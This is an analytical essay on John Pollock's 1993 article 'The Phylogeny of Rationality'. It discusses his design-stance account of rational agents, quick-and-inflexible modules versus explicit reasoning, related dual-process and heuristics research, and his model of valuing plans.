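# John L. Pollock's "The Phylogeny of Rationality" and its quick-and-inflexible modules

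## The 1993 argument: rationality as the solution to a design problem

John L. Pollock's *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993) is a philosophical article in the journal *Cognitive Science* (volume 17, number 4, pages 563–588) about how an agent must think to count as rational. Pollock (1940–2009) studied physics, philosophy and mathematics before taking a doctorate in philosophy, and he taught at the University of Arizona from 1978, according to the university's obituary on johnpollock.us. In 1985 he started OSCAR, a computer architecture for a rational agent. He explains in *Epistemology*, a 2008 interview, that he did so because he distrusted philosophical theories that nobody had tried to run on a computer.

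This section takes its thesis from the article's abstract and the detailed reasoning from Pollock's later writings. The most detailed of these is the draft first chapter of *Rational Cognition*, which Pollock lists as part of "a book in the works" in his lecture outline *Rational Cognition in OSCAR* (1999). In a footnote to his 2001 paper *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock writes that the cycle of belief, evaluation and action at the centre of his theory first appeared in the 1993 article and became the basis of his book *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995).

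Philosophers have mostly studied rationality by asking whether particular pieces of thinking seem rational, then looking for rules that fit their judgments. Pollock grants this method some successes. The central rule of decision theory is to maximise expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability, and he thinks people come to accept this rule by reflecting on examples. But even if intuition reveals how rational thought is structured, we can still ask why it should be structured that way and what would be wrong with an agent that worked differently.

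To address those questions, Pollock took what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the design stance: one imagines having to build the agent, states what it is for, and asks what it would need to succeed. In the 1993 abstract, a rational agent has beliefs about its environment, likes or dislikes its situation, and tries to change the world when it doesn't entirely like it. One can therefore judge a system of cognition by how likely it is to bring about situations that the agent likes. Pollock argues that a considerable part of the structure of rationality follows as the only apparent solution to logical and feasibility problems in designing such an agent.

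*Evaluative Cognition* gives a good example of a feasibility problem. No real agent can work out and store the best action for every possible state of the world, because there are too many states. Pollock calculates that even if only 300 features of the world mattered, and each could take just two values, there would be 2^300 states, or about 10^90. That is twelve orders of magnitude more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. To make the search manageable, Pollock argues, an agent must set goals. It picks out parts of the world that it can change and that affect how good its situation is, then looks for plans that would change them.

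### Once round the loop

Pollock calls the cycle the doxastic-conative loop, where "doxastic" refers to belief and "conative" to liking and wanting. Jocelyn Paine's review of *Cognitive Carpentry*, *We have the technology* (Times Higher Education, 1996), gives the everyday example of someone who is out shopping when it starts to snow.

The shopper sees flakes and comes to believe that it is snowing, through epistemic cognition, which is thinking about what to believe. The shopper loathes cold, so the situation now looks bad, and the shopper turns to practical cognition, which is thinking about what to do. Pollock lists five parts: the shopper evaluates the situation, adopts the goal of getting warm, constructs plans for getting warm (such as going home to the fire or waiting in a café), adopts one of them and carries it out. At home, where there is a fire and no snow, the shopper forms new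 beliefs, likes or dislikes what they describe, and the cycle begins again. Throughout, the shopper evaluates the world as believed, so someone who mistook drifting ash for snow would also go home.

Pollock holds that the main function of thinking is to direct activity, so epistemic cognition serves practical cognition. He still insists that the two are different. He argues that working out what to believe cannot be a special case of working out what to do, because this would create a regress. Deciding what to do requires beliefs about one's situation. If forming a belief required a decision, that decision would require earlier beliefs, and so on without end. This regress is an example of a logical problem rather than one of feasibility. Practical cognition cannot be reduced to epistemic cognition either, because an agent can conclude that it should do something and still not do it.

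He adds a contrast that I find easier to feel than the regress argument is to follow.

 

A tie between reasons for belief calls for a different response than a tie between actions. If Jones says that it is raining and Smith, whom you trust equally, says that it is not, it is rational to withhold belief. Buridan's ass, in the medieval tale, starved between two equally good bales of hay because it could not choose, when the rational course was to pick one at random.

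The case of Jones and Smith also involves defeasible reasoning, in which an agent reasonably accepts a conclusion but may have to withdraw it when new information arrives. Jones's word was a good reason to believe in the rain until Smith spoke. New information can also break the link between a reason and its conclusion without supporting the opposite conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The OSCAR Project* gives Pollock's example of an object that looks red, which is a reason to think it is red. If you then learn that red lights are shining on it, you lose that reason but gain no reason to think it isn't red. Pollock counts defeasible reasoning among the things a designer has to provide because an agent that believed nothing until it had proof could hardly complete the loop. He also includes quick-and-inflexible modules, which are fast special-purpose processes that work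 without step-by-step reasoning.

### Why "phylogeny"

A phylogeny is the line of descent of a species or trait. Tooby and Cosmides (1989), in *Adaptation versus Phylogeny*, distinguish two ways of bringing evolution into the study of behaviour. Researchers who take the phylogenetic approach look for mental continuities between humans and other animals, while those who study adaptation look at abilities peculiar to one species and its niche. Pollock's design argument is closer to the study of adaptation, despite the paper's title. He reasons from a problem to a structure that would solve it, and this reasoning would apply equally to a robot with no ancestors.

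In *Cognitive Carpentry*, Pollock offers something more like a phylogeny, grading agents by how they act on their environment to make survival more likely. Hitchcock (1999) reports the grades in *John L. Pollock's theory of rationality*. The simplest agents react to perceptual input and never learn. More complex agents acquire new reflexes through conditioning, which requires built-in likes and dislikes. Agents at the next grade form mental representations of the world by reasoning but still respond to them by reflex, perhaps with some conditioning. The most complex agents use their beliefs and likings together to decide what to do, whether they are choosing a single act or a lifelong plan. In Hitchcock's account, Pollock orders the grades by complexity and makes no claim about which animals reached which grade or when.

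### Human rationality and rationality in general

If evolution produced one solution to the design problem, some of its features may be accidental. Pollock therefore separates human rationality from generic rationality. People know how to think roughly as they know how to ride a bicycle or speak a language. They make mistakes, but they can often tell when they have. Human rationality consists of the rules that describe this know-how. Generic rationality belongs to any agent that solves the design problem, however it does so.

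Pollock's example is modus tollens, a rule of logic. If we know that the street is wet whenever it has rained, modus ponens lets us infer "the street is wet" from "it has rained", and modus tollens lets us infer "it has not rained" from "the street is not wet". Pollock reads the psychological evidence as showing that people find modus ponens natural, but find modus tollens unnatural until they learn it. An artificial agent that had modus tollens from the start, but otherwise thought exactly as people do, would depart from the human pattern, yet nobody would call it irrational for that.

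Hitchcock uses a comparison to cars to show why the distinction matters. That a car should go left when the driver turns the wheel left is a fact about how cars work, but describing existing cars cannot settle whether a steering wheel is a good way to control one. Nor can one assume that human thinking is well designed because it evolved. Hitchcock points to the appendix and male nipples, and asks what similar leftovers there might be in the way people reason. The appeal to evolution is also circular, since biologists relied on human standards of reasoning to establish the theory.

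### What the agent is for

The design stance requires a purpose, which in the 1993 abstract is to bring about situations that the agent likes. By that standard alone, an agent built to like everything would succeed completely. In the later draft, Pollock considers purposes behind the likings. For living things, he prefers the propagation of the genome to the more obvious candidate, survival, which he says rests on a simplistic view of evolution. Artificial agents may have entirely different purposes. For example, the designer of a kamikaze robot doesn't want it to survive or reproduce.

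So no purpose is privileged. Pollock replies that this matters less than one would expect, because much the same abilities help with all of them. A robot on a suicide mission has to represent its surroundings, reason both deductively and defeasibly, and plan well ahead, or it will probably never reach its target. An animal that needs to eat and breed benefits from the same abilities. This overlap provides a fairly neutral standpoint for comparing cognitive architectures.

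This is plausible, though Pollock supports it with a few cases and no proof, and it depends heavily on two conditions he attaches. The agent must operate in a complex and uncooperative environment, and it must already run on the doxastic-conative loop. Bacteria spread their genes very successfully without beliefs or plans, so the purpose alone does not call for rationality. Pollock's claim is about agents that pursue their purposes by believing, liking and planning.

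Pollock's picture of the design problem may also be too narrow. In *Pollock on Practical Reasoning* (2002), Hitchcock calls the resulting model of practical reasoning solipsistic, egoistic and unsocial. An agent that has to live among others might need features that a solitary agent doesn't. Pollock partly anticipated this in the draft, where he remarks that agents in a society face coordination problems and that moral constraints are presumably a solution.

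Purpose also determines how much truth an agent needs. Pollock shows that it is hard to say what aiming for true beliefs means. An agent that believed everything would have many true beliefs, one that believed nothing would have no false ones, and one that believed only statements of the form "P or not P" would have only true ones, but none of these agents would get anything done. The beliefs worth having are those that help the agent act. Sometimes these must be true, as with a belief about whether a tiger is about to eat you. But someone who had to solve a problem in quantum mechanics to cross the front lawn would struggle to reach the house. A rough rule, such as that people who try to walk over a tricycle are apt to fall, serves better because it is simple enough to use.

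### Does "only apparent" mean "only"?

Pollock's count of 2^300 states rules out any agent that stores a separate best action for each state. It does not rule out an agent that uses a compact rule to compute a tolerable action from what it perceives, with no table and no explicit goals. That design may fail too, but someone would have to show that it does. Even a decisive argument against one rival design gives little reason to reject others that nobody has thought of.

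Pollock's own writings strengthen this worry in two ways. First, he advises designers to look at how an existing system solves a problem, and adds that for most sophisticated cognitive tasks, humans are the only existing system. A designer who starts with humans will naturally see the human solution as the obvious one. Second, after 25 years of work on OSCAR, he reports that armchair theories are never precise enough to implement, and that once made precise they never work as expected. If philosophers are so often wrong about what their own designs will do, their sense that no other design would work deserves limited trust.

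In *Cognitive Carpentry*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes it, Pollock makes implementability a necessary condition for a correct theory of rationality. A working program shows that a design can succeed, but not that a different one would fail.

In Pollock's defence, he mostly doesn't claim that every design problem has only one solution. The 1993 thesis covers "a considerable amount" of the structure of rationality, and it presents the solutions only as the apparent ones. In the draft, Pollock writes that there is "often only one obvious way" to solve certain design problems, and that there is no reason to expect a single solution, or even a single best one, in every case. He expects the constraints to fix much of the general structure but leave many details open. Yet he goes too far once, when he argues that all sophisticated autonomous rational agents must share features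 such as defeasible reasoning because these are "the only or the only obvious way" to solve certain problems. The conclusion would follow if these features were the only way to solve the problems, but not if they were merely the only obvious way.

The argument holds up better if it is itself treated as defeasible. If a careful search turns up one workable design, it is reasonable to expect rational agents to have it until someone produces another. Pollock himself produced another on a central point. He holds that human values rest on how much a person likes a whole situation, but Hitchcock notes that *Cognitive Carpentry* allows for a rational agent that starts from likings for particular features of situations, provided it can measure and combine those likings.

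## Fast modules and explicit reasoning: which does what, and which prevails

The loop of believing, liking and acting is only useful if the agent completes it in time. A shopper caught in the snow can spend a minute thinking about where to get warm, but someone who has stepped in front of a bus has no time to deliberate. Pollock's solution is a mind that uses two kinds of process, which he describes most fully in *The Architecture of Epistemic Cognition*, the draft second chapter of *Rational Cognition*.

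Explicit reasoning, which Pollock also calls ratiocination, goes step by step because each new belief rests on earlier ones. The human brain is slow hardware and makes up for this by doing many things at once, but that helps little with reasoning, where each step depends on the one before. Faster hardware would not remove the difference in speed between modules and reasoning, so Pollock wants modules in artificial agents too.

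A quick-and-inflexible module avoids the chain. Pollock traces the idea of such modules to his books of 1989 and 1995. They are fast because they use parallel processing and rely on built-in assumptions about the environment, which the agent doesn't have to establish. These assumptions also make them inflexible. When an assumption is false, the module still answers just as quickly, but the answer is wrong.

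### Catching a baseball

Pollock's usual example is a fielder chasing a baseball. Reasoning about parabolas would take the fielder too long, and it would require figures for the ball's speed and direction, which people rarely have. Pollock supposes that people have a built-in mechanism that quickly estimates where the ball is going from a rough, non-numerical sense of its speed and direction. The mechanism assumes that nothing will get in the way. If the ball is about to hit a telephone pole, the estimate is worthless, and the fielder has to wait until the ball bounces off before predicting again.

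In Pollock's favourite example, reasoning only gives the fielder grounds to discard the module's estimate of where the ball will go. The fielder knows that balls bounce off poles, but this knowledge gives no reason to expect the ball in any other particular spot, and working out the ricochet would take too long. So the fielder waits for the same module to produce another estimate. As with the object under red lights, the old conclusion loses its support and no new one takes its place. Reasoning therefore does not override the module, since that would mean replacing its output with that of another process.

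There is also evidence that fielders don't predict the landing place at all. In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls* (1995), McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser filmed fielders running for fly balls, partly with a camera on the fielder's shoulder, to plot the ball's path as the fielder saw it. They proposed that fielders run so that the ball's image moves in a straight line against the background, changing speed or direction whenever it starts to curve. A fielder who keeps doing this will meet the ball without knowing beforehand where it will land. The films fitted the proposal. The ball's image stayed close to a straight line, and the fielders ran along curved paths, although they could have run directly to the landing place if they had known it.

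This is mostly a problem for Pollock's example rather than his point. Steering by the image is fast, specialised and unreasoned, and it takes even less computation than the shortcut he imagined. But it conflicts with one detail of the theory. Pollock writes that a module outputs a belief, which reasoning can then assess, whereas a fielder who steers by the image is already running and has no belief about the landing place to assess. Elsewhere in the same chapter he allows for processes that produce actions directly, and catching a ball seems to be one of them. He also holds that nobody can observe a module's workings by introspection, so he had little reason to be confident about what this one computes.

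### Judging what is likely

Pollock thinks that modules carry out most everyday inductive and probabilistic inference as well as guiding movement, which makes them more important to a theory of rationality. He cites *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), in which the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman argued that people estimate probabilities with a few rules of thumb, such as judging how closely a case resembles a stereotype, and that these rules are generally useful but produce systematic errors. Pollock takes from them the idea that people judge probabilities without calculating. The claim that the rules are modules is his own addition, since someone could also follow a rule of thumb deliberately.

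*Rethinking Rationality*, by Samuels, Stich and Tremoulet, describes several of the experiments behind this research. In one, Kahneman and Tversky told people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and asked how likely it was that a given description was of an engineer. Other participants were told there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. One description, of a man called Dick, was written to give no clue to his profession, and the median answer for him was 50 per cent in both groups. When asked about a man chosen at random, with no description, the groups gave the correct median answers of 30 and 70 per cent.

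These results fit Pollock's picture well. Without a description, people have nothing to compare with a stereotype, so they fall back on explicit reasoning about the proportions. Even a useless description sets off that comparison, and people then accept the result. The experiment shows a quick judgment displacing a calculation that the same people could easily do, though it doesn't prove that the comparison is a module.

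Evolutionary psychologists explain such errors in a way close to Pollock's idea of built-in assumptions. According to Samuels and colleagues, they hold that the modules evolved to use information in the forms in which our ancestors met it. Casscells and colleagues asked staff and students at Harvard Medical School how likely it is that someone who tests positive for a disease is ill, if the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5 per cent. Of every 1,000 people, one will be ill and about 50 will test positive without being ill, so the answer is about 2 per cent. Only 18 per cent of the group came close, and 45 per cent answered 95 per cent. When Cosmides and Tooby restated the problem in counts of people, in *Are Humans Good Intuitive Statisticians After All?* (1996), about three-quarters of their participants got it right. A module that evolved to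 use counts would explain the improvement, but so would the simpler possibility that counts make the explicit arithmetic easier.

Psychologists have long argued about how badly such findings reflect on people. Quillette's *The Need for Rationality in a Hostile World* (2021) describes a debate between "Meliorists", who think human reasoning could be better, and "Panglossians", who have more faith in it. Pollock partly agrees with both sides, because he thinks a good designer would give an agent shortcuts that sometimes fail, but that the agent ought to correct them when they do.

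### The two jobs of reasoning

In Pollock's account, reasoning handles situations that no quick-and-inflexible (Q&I) module fits, and it monitors the modules and overrides them when necessary. He describes a rational agent as "a bundle of Q&I modules with reasoning sitting on top" and adjusting their output. His lecture slides *Rational Agents* describe the same two jobs.

An agent accepts a module's output unless it has an explicit reason not to. When it has no time to reason, it relies on the module even if the output is wrong, and Pollock doubts that any agent could survive in a hostile world by reasoning alone. But when the agent has time to reason and its reasoning disagrees with a module, it should follow the reasoning. *The Theoretical Basis*, a chapter of the manual for his OSCAR program, calls this "a mark of rationality".

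An agent could also do without reasoning altogether. Pollock thinks it quite possible that many moderately sophisticated animals run on modules alone. The question of which should take precedence arises only once a designer, or evolution, adds reasoning. Pollock argues that it would then make little sense for modules to override reasoning, since correcting them is one of reasoning's main purposes.

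The word "module" was already familiar in cognitive science from Jerry Fodor's *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1985) defines a module as a system that draws inferences but has access to only some of what the person knows. Fodor's best evidence is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. Measuring the lines overrides the belief that they differ, but they still look unequal.

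Pollock and Fodor agree that modules are fast and specialised, but they disagree about how much of the mind is modular. Fodor's modules mainly serve perception and language. He thinks real thought draws on everything a person knows, and he objects to theories that build it from special-purpose heuristics, which he calls "jumped-up habits". Pollock assigns most ordinary induction to such heuristics and reserves wide-ranging thought for cases that need it. His modules can also take beliefs as inputs, so they work further from the senses than Fodor's typically do.

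Pollock's division is closer to the dual-process theories that Evans and Stanovich (2013) trace to psychology in the 1970s and 1980s, which distinguish fast, automatic "Type 1" thinking from slow, effortful "Type 2" thinking. These theories are mostly meant to explain what people do, whereas Pollock's rule of precedence is about what a rational agent should do. The psychologists' findings are still relevant to whether anyone could follow that rule.

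### How does the agent know when to intervene?

An agent seems to need the right answer before it can tell that a module has gone wrong. If the agent has to reason its way to that answer every time, the module saves no time or effort.

Pollock avoids the worst of this by making acceptance the default. The agent doesn't check everything, and intervenes only when it has an explicit reason for doubt. The draft chapter doesn't discuss where that reason would come from in the case of modules, but its discussion of thinking about one's own thinking gives a partial answer. Someone who has learned to distrust colours under coloured lights need only notice the lights, without first working out the true colours. Similarly, an agent could learn the conditions under which a module tends to fail and watch for them.

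Pollock's discussion of the gambler's fallacy, in which someone expects a run of bad luck to make good luck more likely, shows that people can avoid a reasoning error with little understanding of it. He thinks that most people who avoid the fallacy can't say exactly what is wrong with it, but have learned from experience that reasoning that way gets them into trouble.

This means monitoring takes little effort, but it only works for kinds of error the agent has met before and recognises again. Even well-trained people miss errors they are equipped to catch. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. As Samuels and colleagues report, 89 per cent of people without statistical training thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement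 than to be a bank teller. That cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The same mistake was made by 85 per cent of graduate students in decision science at Stanford's business school, who surely knew the rule but had nothing to prompt them to apply it.

Dual-process researchers have recently looked for that prompt in the fast processes themselves. In a model by the psychologist Pennycook, one problem can trigger several fast responses at once, and slower thinking begins if the person detects a conflict between them. In *Advancing Theorizing about Fast-and-Slow Thinking* (2023), Wim De Neys similarly proposes that people become uncertain when two competing intuitions are about equally strong, and that enough uncertainty starts deliberation, which stops when the uncertainty has fallen. Neither model requires anyone to work out the right answer before starting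 to deliberate.

Experiments suggest that people detect such conflicts. De Neys and Glumicic (2008), in *Conflict Monitoring in Dual Process Theories of Thinking*, had people think aloud while solving problems like the one about engineers and lawyers. When the description pointed one way and the proportions the other, participants hardly ever mentioned the proportions and mostly answered from the stereotype. But they took longer than on problems without a conflict, looked back at the proportions more, and remembered them better in a surprise test. They had apparently registered that something was wrong but couldn't say so.

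If this is right, Pollock's second job should be split between fast processes, which do much of the monitoring, and explicit reasoning, which comes in afterwards, if at all. That would solve the problem of how much effort monitoring takes, but the agent could then correct itself only when a second intuition disagreed with the first, and some mistakes may not produce one. Larue, Hough and Juvina (2018) built a computer model on a related hypothesis, that an answer which comes quickly creates a feeling of rightness, which then affects how much further thinking a person does. If so, a module's wrong answers would be hardest to catch when they come quickly and feel right.

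De Neys and Glumicic's participants also show that detecting a problem is not enough to override a shortcut, since most of them still gave the stereotyped answer. In *Irrationality and cognition* (2008), Pollock later traced all irrationality to this difficulty in overriding shortcuts. He never had to settle how monitoring would work in a running program, because the version of OSCAR that *The Theoretical Basis* describes could accept modules but had none.

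### When more thinking makes things worse

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that simple rules often do as well as elaborate reasoning, or better. One of his examples, "the familiarity heuristic", is listed on Pollock's slides next to catching a baseball. In *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002), Goldstein and Gigerenzer describe asking students whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. About two-thirds of the American students correctly chose San Diego. All of the German students did, although they knew far less about American cities. Many of them had heard of San Diego but not San Antonio, so they picked the name they knew. The rule works because people talk more about large cities than small ones. A single pair of cities proves little about how often it succeeds, but a German student who ignored it and reasoned from the little geography they knew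 could have done worse.

Slow thinking can also fail after people override a quick answer. *The Cognitive Science of Rationality* notes that they may deliberate in a biased way, or may lack the knowledge of probability or logic needed to correct it. Giving reasoning the final say therefore needs some justification.

Pollock's best reply is that final authority includes the authority to defer. An agent can learn that its hunches about city sizes are more accurate than its explicit reasoning about them, and so decide not to override the hunches. In his example of people restraining explicit reasoning itself, mathematicians wait for someone to check a long proof before accepting its conclusion, even when every step looks valid, because they have learned that long deductions often contain mistakes.

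If an agent overrides its hunch without knowing that its reasoning is worse, Pollock would probably say that the override is rational but happens to turn out badly. He argues that rules for thinking can refer only to an agent's internal states, such as its beliefs about how reliable a process is. An agent can respond to the actual reliability of a process only through what it has learned about it.

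This protects the agent from blame, but it doesn't fully answer a designer, who may know things about reliability that the agent never will. Pollock says that one should judge a cognitive architecture by how well it achieves its design goal, and by that standard a designer could sensibly put some modules beyond the agent's control. In Fodor's example, you blink when a trusted friend jabs a finger towards your eye, however sure you are that the friend will stop. The blink is sometimes unnecessary, but your eye would be in more danger if it closed only after you had reflected. Pollock could exclude reflexes from rational cognition. But the general point that reasoning exists to correct modules doesn't settle whether quick judgments about danger, people or probabilities should also be hard to override. That depends on how often each module is right and how well the agent reasons about the same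 matters.

### Can an unconscious inference be irrational?

Pollock also argues that a process can be rational or irrational only if the agent can observe it by introspection. This includes reasoning, whose course people can follow, but excludes modules, because people can observe only their output. Pollock says the same of vision. A person who sees pink elephants may be ill or drunk, but is not irrational for seeing them.

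His reason is that norms are for correcting oneself. People can often tell when their reasoning has gone wrong, much as a cyclist feels the bicycle lean, and in his 2008 interview Pollock adds that noticing this moves them to correct it. If nobody can monitor a process, he sees no point in saying that norms govern it, though one can still describe how it works. How people handle their modules is still open to criticism, because they can observe themselves accepting or rejecting an output. The first impression that Linda is a feminist bank teller is therefore neither rational nor irrational, but a statistician who has time to think and still accepts it has made a mistake.

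Quilty-Dunn (2022), in *Unconscious Rationalization*, argues that some hidden processes are a form of irrational reasoning. The evidence comes from research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions clash with their beliefs. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith had people do a dull, pointless task and then paid them $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was fun. Those paid $1 later reported liking the task more than those paid $20. On Quilty-Dunn's account, they unconsciously inferred that the task must have been worthwhile, because they were smart and a smart person would only freely do something worthwhile.

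If the process is an inference, it should respond to evidence against its premises. Quilty-Dunn cites experiments in which the effect disappeared after people received fake personality results telling them that they were irrational and immoral. By contrast, people who are told that they are looking at a stereogram, a flat picture designed to create an illusion of depth, still see the depth.

This is awkward for Pollock, who pairs speed with hidden processing and flexibility with processing that people can observe. The inference Quilty-Dunn describes is hidden but sensitive to what the person believes. Pollock's own theory of perception makes the exclusion harder to defend. He argues there that seeing something red can justify the belief that it is red, because the mind can respond to its internal states without the person thinking about them. If unnoticed states can justify a belief, he needs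 a further reason why unnoticed steps between beliefs can't count against a belief.

Pollock does have a reason to exempt steps the thinker can't observe, in the idea that norms are for self-correction. The person paid $1 can't watch the inference happen, but can compare the resulting belief that the task was fun with an hour of boredom. Pollock could criticise the person for keeping the belief without that check, while leaving the hidden steps for psychologists to explain. Quilty-Dunn would reply that the fault was drawing the conclusion in order to feel better, not keeping it unchecked. The two disagree about what a charge of irrationality is for. If it is advice to the thinker, Pollock's restriction makes sense, because nobody can act on advice about steps they can't observe. But there is no good reason to exempt those steps if the charge is a diagnosis of how a belief came about.

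## Shortcuts in valuing and deciding, 1995 to 2008

An agent deciding what to do has as little time as one deciding what to believe, and it has more to calculate. In the OSCAR manual chapter *The Theoretical Basis*, Pollock says the ideal way to judge a plan is to take each situation it might lead to, work out how much the agent would like that situation if its relevant beliefs were true, and weight the result by the situation's probability. Because this is too laborious for everyday use, he has quick-and-inflexible modules supply rough estimates instead. Explicit reasoning can override these estimates, just as it can override a module's beliefs.

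Modules also supply goals. A newborn baby can't work out that eating will improve its situation, and it would starve while collecting the evidence. Pollock therefore gives agents "optative dispositions", modules that propose goals before the agent knows enough to judge them. Some of these modules are built in, and others come from conditioning. In people, they produce desires. Wanting something is a good enough reason to pursue it, but a belief that getting it wouldn't improve matters much should override the desire. Pollock adds that people sometimes find it difficult to override a desire in this way.

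### What an agent can afford to store

In *Evaluative Cognition*, Pollock uses his figure of 2^300 possible states to argue against Markov decision planners. These programs build a tree of complete states of the world, linked by the actions that lead from one to another with some probability. Given a value for every state, they search for the best action in each. They don't use the goals that keep an ordinary agent's search manageable, and outside very simple worlds there are far too many states to cover.

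A plan can reach its goal without being good, though. Pollock imagines someone who wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a playful friend who will provide it if they eat a dill pickle first. Eating the pickle would get them the ice cream but also spoil it. So the agent has to evaluate the whole plan, including its side effects and risks, which requires values that it can multiply by probabilities and add up.

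Rational choice theory, which underlies much of economics, starts from preferences. People can't look inward and find a number for how much they value something, but they can tell which of two things they prefer. Frank Ramsey and Leonard Savage independently proved that if someone's preferences cover certain wagers and obey some plausible axioms, one can construct a numerical measure of value from their preference ranking. Pollock accepts the proof, but it shows only that the measure exists. He argues that no mind could work by storing the ranking and deriving the numbers from it.

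Pollock considers 150 a low estimate of the number of simple features of a situation that matter to someone. People choose between combinations of features, so ranking the features individually isn't enough. If each feature is either included or left out, there are 2^150 combinations, or about 1.4 × 10^45. Pollock's own figure is 2^300, apparently because he counts each feature's presence and absence separately and includes combinations that contain both. In a smaller example, he also gives 2^60 as about 8 × 10^19, when it is about 1.2 × 10^18. Even with 2^150 combinations, a person couldn't store a ranking of them all, because that number is vastly greater than the roughly one billion bits that human long-term memory holds, according to an estimate by Thomas Landauer that Pollock cites.

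Pollock's alternative is a table that gives each simple feature a number. The agent adds the numbers by default, and stores a separate value for a combination only when the sum would be wrong. Here is a small table with invented numbers.

| Situation | How the agent gets the value | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | stored | 10 |
| A walk | stored | 4 |
| Coffee | stored | 3 |
| A dill pickle | stored | 2 |
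| Ice cream after a pickle | stored as an exception | 3 |
| Ice cream with coffee | stored as an exception | 15 |
| Ice cream and a walk | 10 + 4 | 14 |
| Ice cream after a pickle, and a walk | 3 + 4 | 7 |
| Ice cream with coffee, after a pickle | 3 + 15 − 10 | 8 |

The pickle alone is worth 2 and the ice cream alone is worth 10. By default they would be worth 12 together, but the agent uses the stored value of 3 instead, so ice cream adds only 1 after a pickle. The friend's offer is therefore worth less than a walk. In the last row, both exceptions include the ice cream, so the agent subtracts its value once to avoid counting it twice.

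A ranking can't do this because it doesn't record how far apart things are. Suppose someone prefers ice cream to a walk and a walk to coffee. You can't tell from the ranking alone whether they would give up the ice cream to have both the walk and the coffee. With the values above they wouldn't, since the walk and the coffee together are worth 7 and the ice cream is worth 10. If the walk were worth 9 and the coffee 8, the ranking would be the same but they would make the trade.

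The table stays small only if most features don't interfere with each other. Pollock defends this assumption by appealing to ordinary causal reasoning. People generally assume that a known cause will keep working when something else is added, until they learn otherwise. For example, eating ice cream starts a process that ends in enjoyment, and they expect it to continue unless they learn that something, such as a pickle, stops it. Adding up values is therefore a form of defeasible reasoning. The table can also hold many exceptions and stay small. With 150 features there are 11,175 pairs, and if a tenth of them interfered, the agent would need about 1,100 extra entries.

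Pollock points out a drawback to this saving. A missing entry can mean that two features don't interfere, or that the agent has never found out whether they do. The agent adds the numbers in both cases, so someone who has never eaten ice cream after a pickle will accept the friend's offer.

### How people do the sums

People rarely consult numbers when they make everyday decisions, but Pollock replies that they handle quantities without numbers all the time. They can see that one line is about twice as long as another, or draw a shape whose area is roughly the average of three irregular shapes, which would be very hard to do by measuring. He thinks modules do this using "analogue representations", which are felt magnitudes rather than figures, and that other modules do the same for value. To value a possible outcome, people imagine it, ask themselves how much they would like it and take the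 feeling as their estimate. To value a plan, they consider several ways it might turn out, with some sense of how likely each is, and "mush them all together" using a module that approximates a weighted average.

People are estimating a total over time. Pollock treats an agent's liking for its situation as the rate at which it gains value, so the value of an outcome is that rate added up over the rest of the agent's life. Suppose you like your situation less by 3 units an hour during two hours of digging, then more by 2 units an hour during five hours in the new garden. The plan is worth −6 + 10, or 4. If the chance that anything will grow is only 80 per cent, the plan is worth −6 + 8, or 2.

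People save effort by considering only what a plan would change. When you are hungry and think about making a sandwich, you imagine the small trouble of going to the kitchen and the pleasure of eating, and ignore everything else. But you can't always consider one plan at a time. Pollock describes someone who plans to visit a friend and then has to run an important errand. There is time for both, but the visit would be too rushed to enjoy, so the best change is to add the errand and drop the visit. In *Thinking about Acting* (2006), Pollock argues that an agent shouldn't try to find the best overall set of plans, because there may not be one and no real agent could find it anyway. The agent should adopt a good set and improve it when something better turns up.

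Hitchcock doubts that people's feelings are precise enough for this. He finds it plausible that people can tell whether they prefer one situation to another more strongly than they prefer a third to a fourth, but he thinks the further assumptions needed to turn such comparisons into a unique numerical scale may not be justified. Pollock compares judging value to judging length, which people must have been able to do before they could make rulers. The comparison helps, but two people who disagree about a length can hold a stick against it, and they have no such check on whether last Tuesday was twice as enjoyable as Monday. Pollock admits that the details of a scale for value remain to be worked out. His account of everyday choice doesn't need one, provided that the felt magnitudes are roughly consistent from one occasion to the next.

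### The traveller who never enjoys herself

Pollock looks for the source of the numbers in the table by considering a woman who longs to travel abroad. She expects to enjoy it, but she hasn't thought about the long flights and the jet lag. She has thought about the foreign food, but she is wrong about whether she will like it. Her desire can't be the basic source of value, because she could discover that it was a mistake.

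In a second version of the story, she can afford to travel and does so for years. She never enjoys it but takes a long time to notice, and when people ask whether she likes foreign travel, she says she really does. Pollock thinks she is right in one sense, because she has a feature-liking, a favourable attitude towards a kind of situation. But travelling doesn't make her like the situation she is in, and she would be irrational to keep pursuing it once she realised this. Situation-liking, her overall feeling of satisfaction with how things are for her now, is what finally counts.

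According to Hitchcock, *Cognitive Carpentry* (1995) treats feature-likings as shortcuts. An agent could in theory work out which features of its past situations caused it to like them, but it has to act before it has the time or experience to do so. Pollock speculates in the book that people acquire feature-likings by imagining kinds of situation and responding to what they imagine. In the 2001 paper, feature-likings become the entries in the table, so each one works like a prediction of how much situation-liking a feature will bring. The traveller's entry for foreign travel is too high, so every holiday she plans with it will look better than it is.

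Situation-liking can also mislead, because it depends on what the agent believes. Pollock discusses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which could convince a physicist that he had found a unified theory when he hadn't. The physicist would be content, but he wanted to actually find the theory. Pollock therefore judges a situation's value by how much the agent would like it if it knew the relevant facts. This is a large correction to his theory, which he compares to Jeremy Bentham's view that only happiness has intrinsic value.

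Pollock objects to skipping all this and building the table in, because an agent can't value democracy without the concept of democracy, and it can't have that concept without knowing a great deal about the world. If a designer built in all that knowledge, the agent would be helpless in any world that didn't match it. A field mouse can innately fear a certain shape overhead, but probably not hawks as such.

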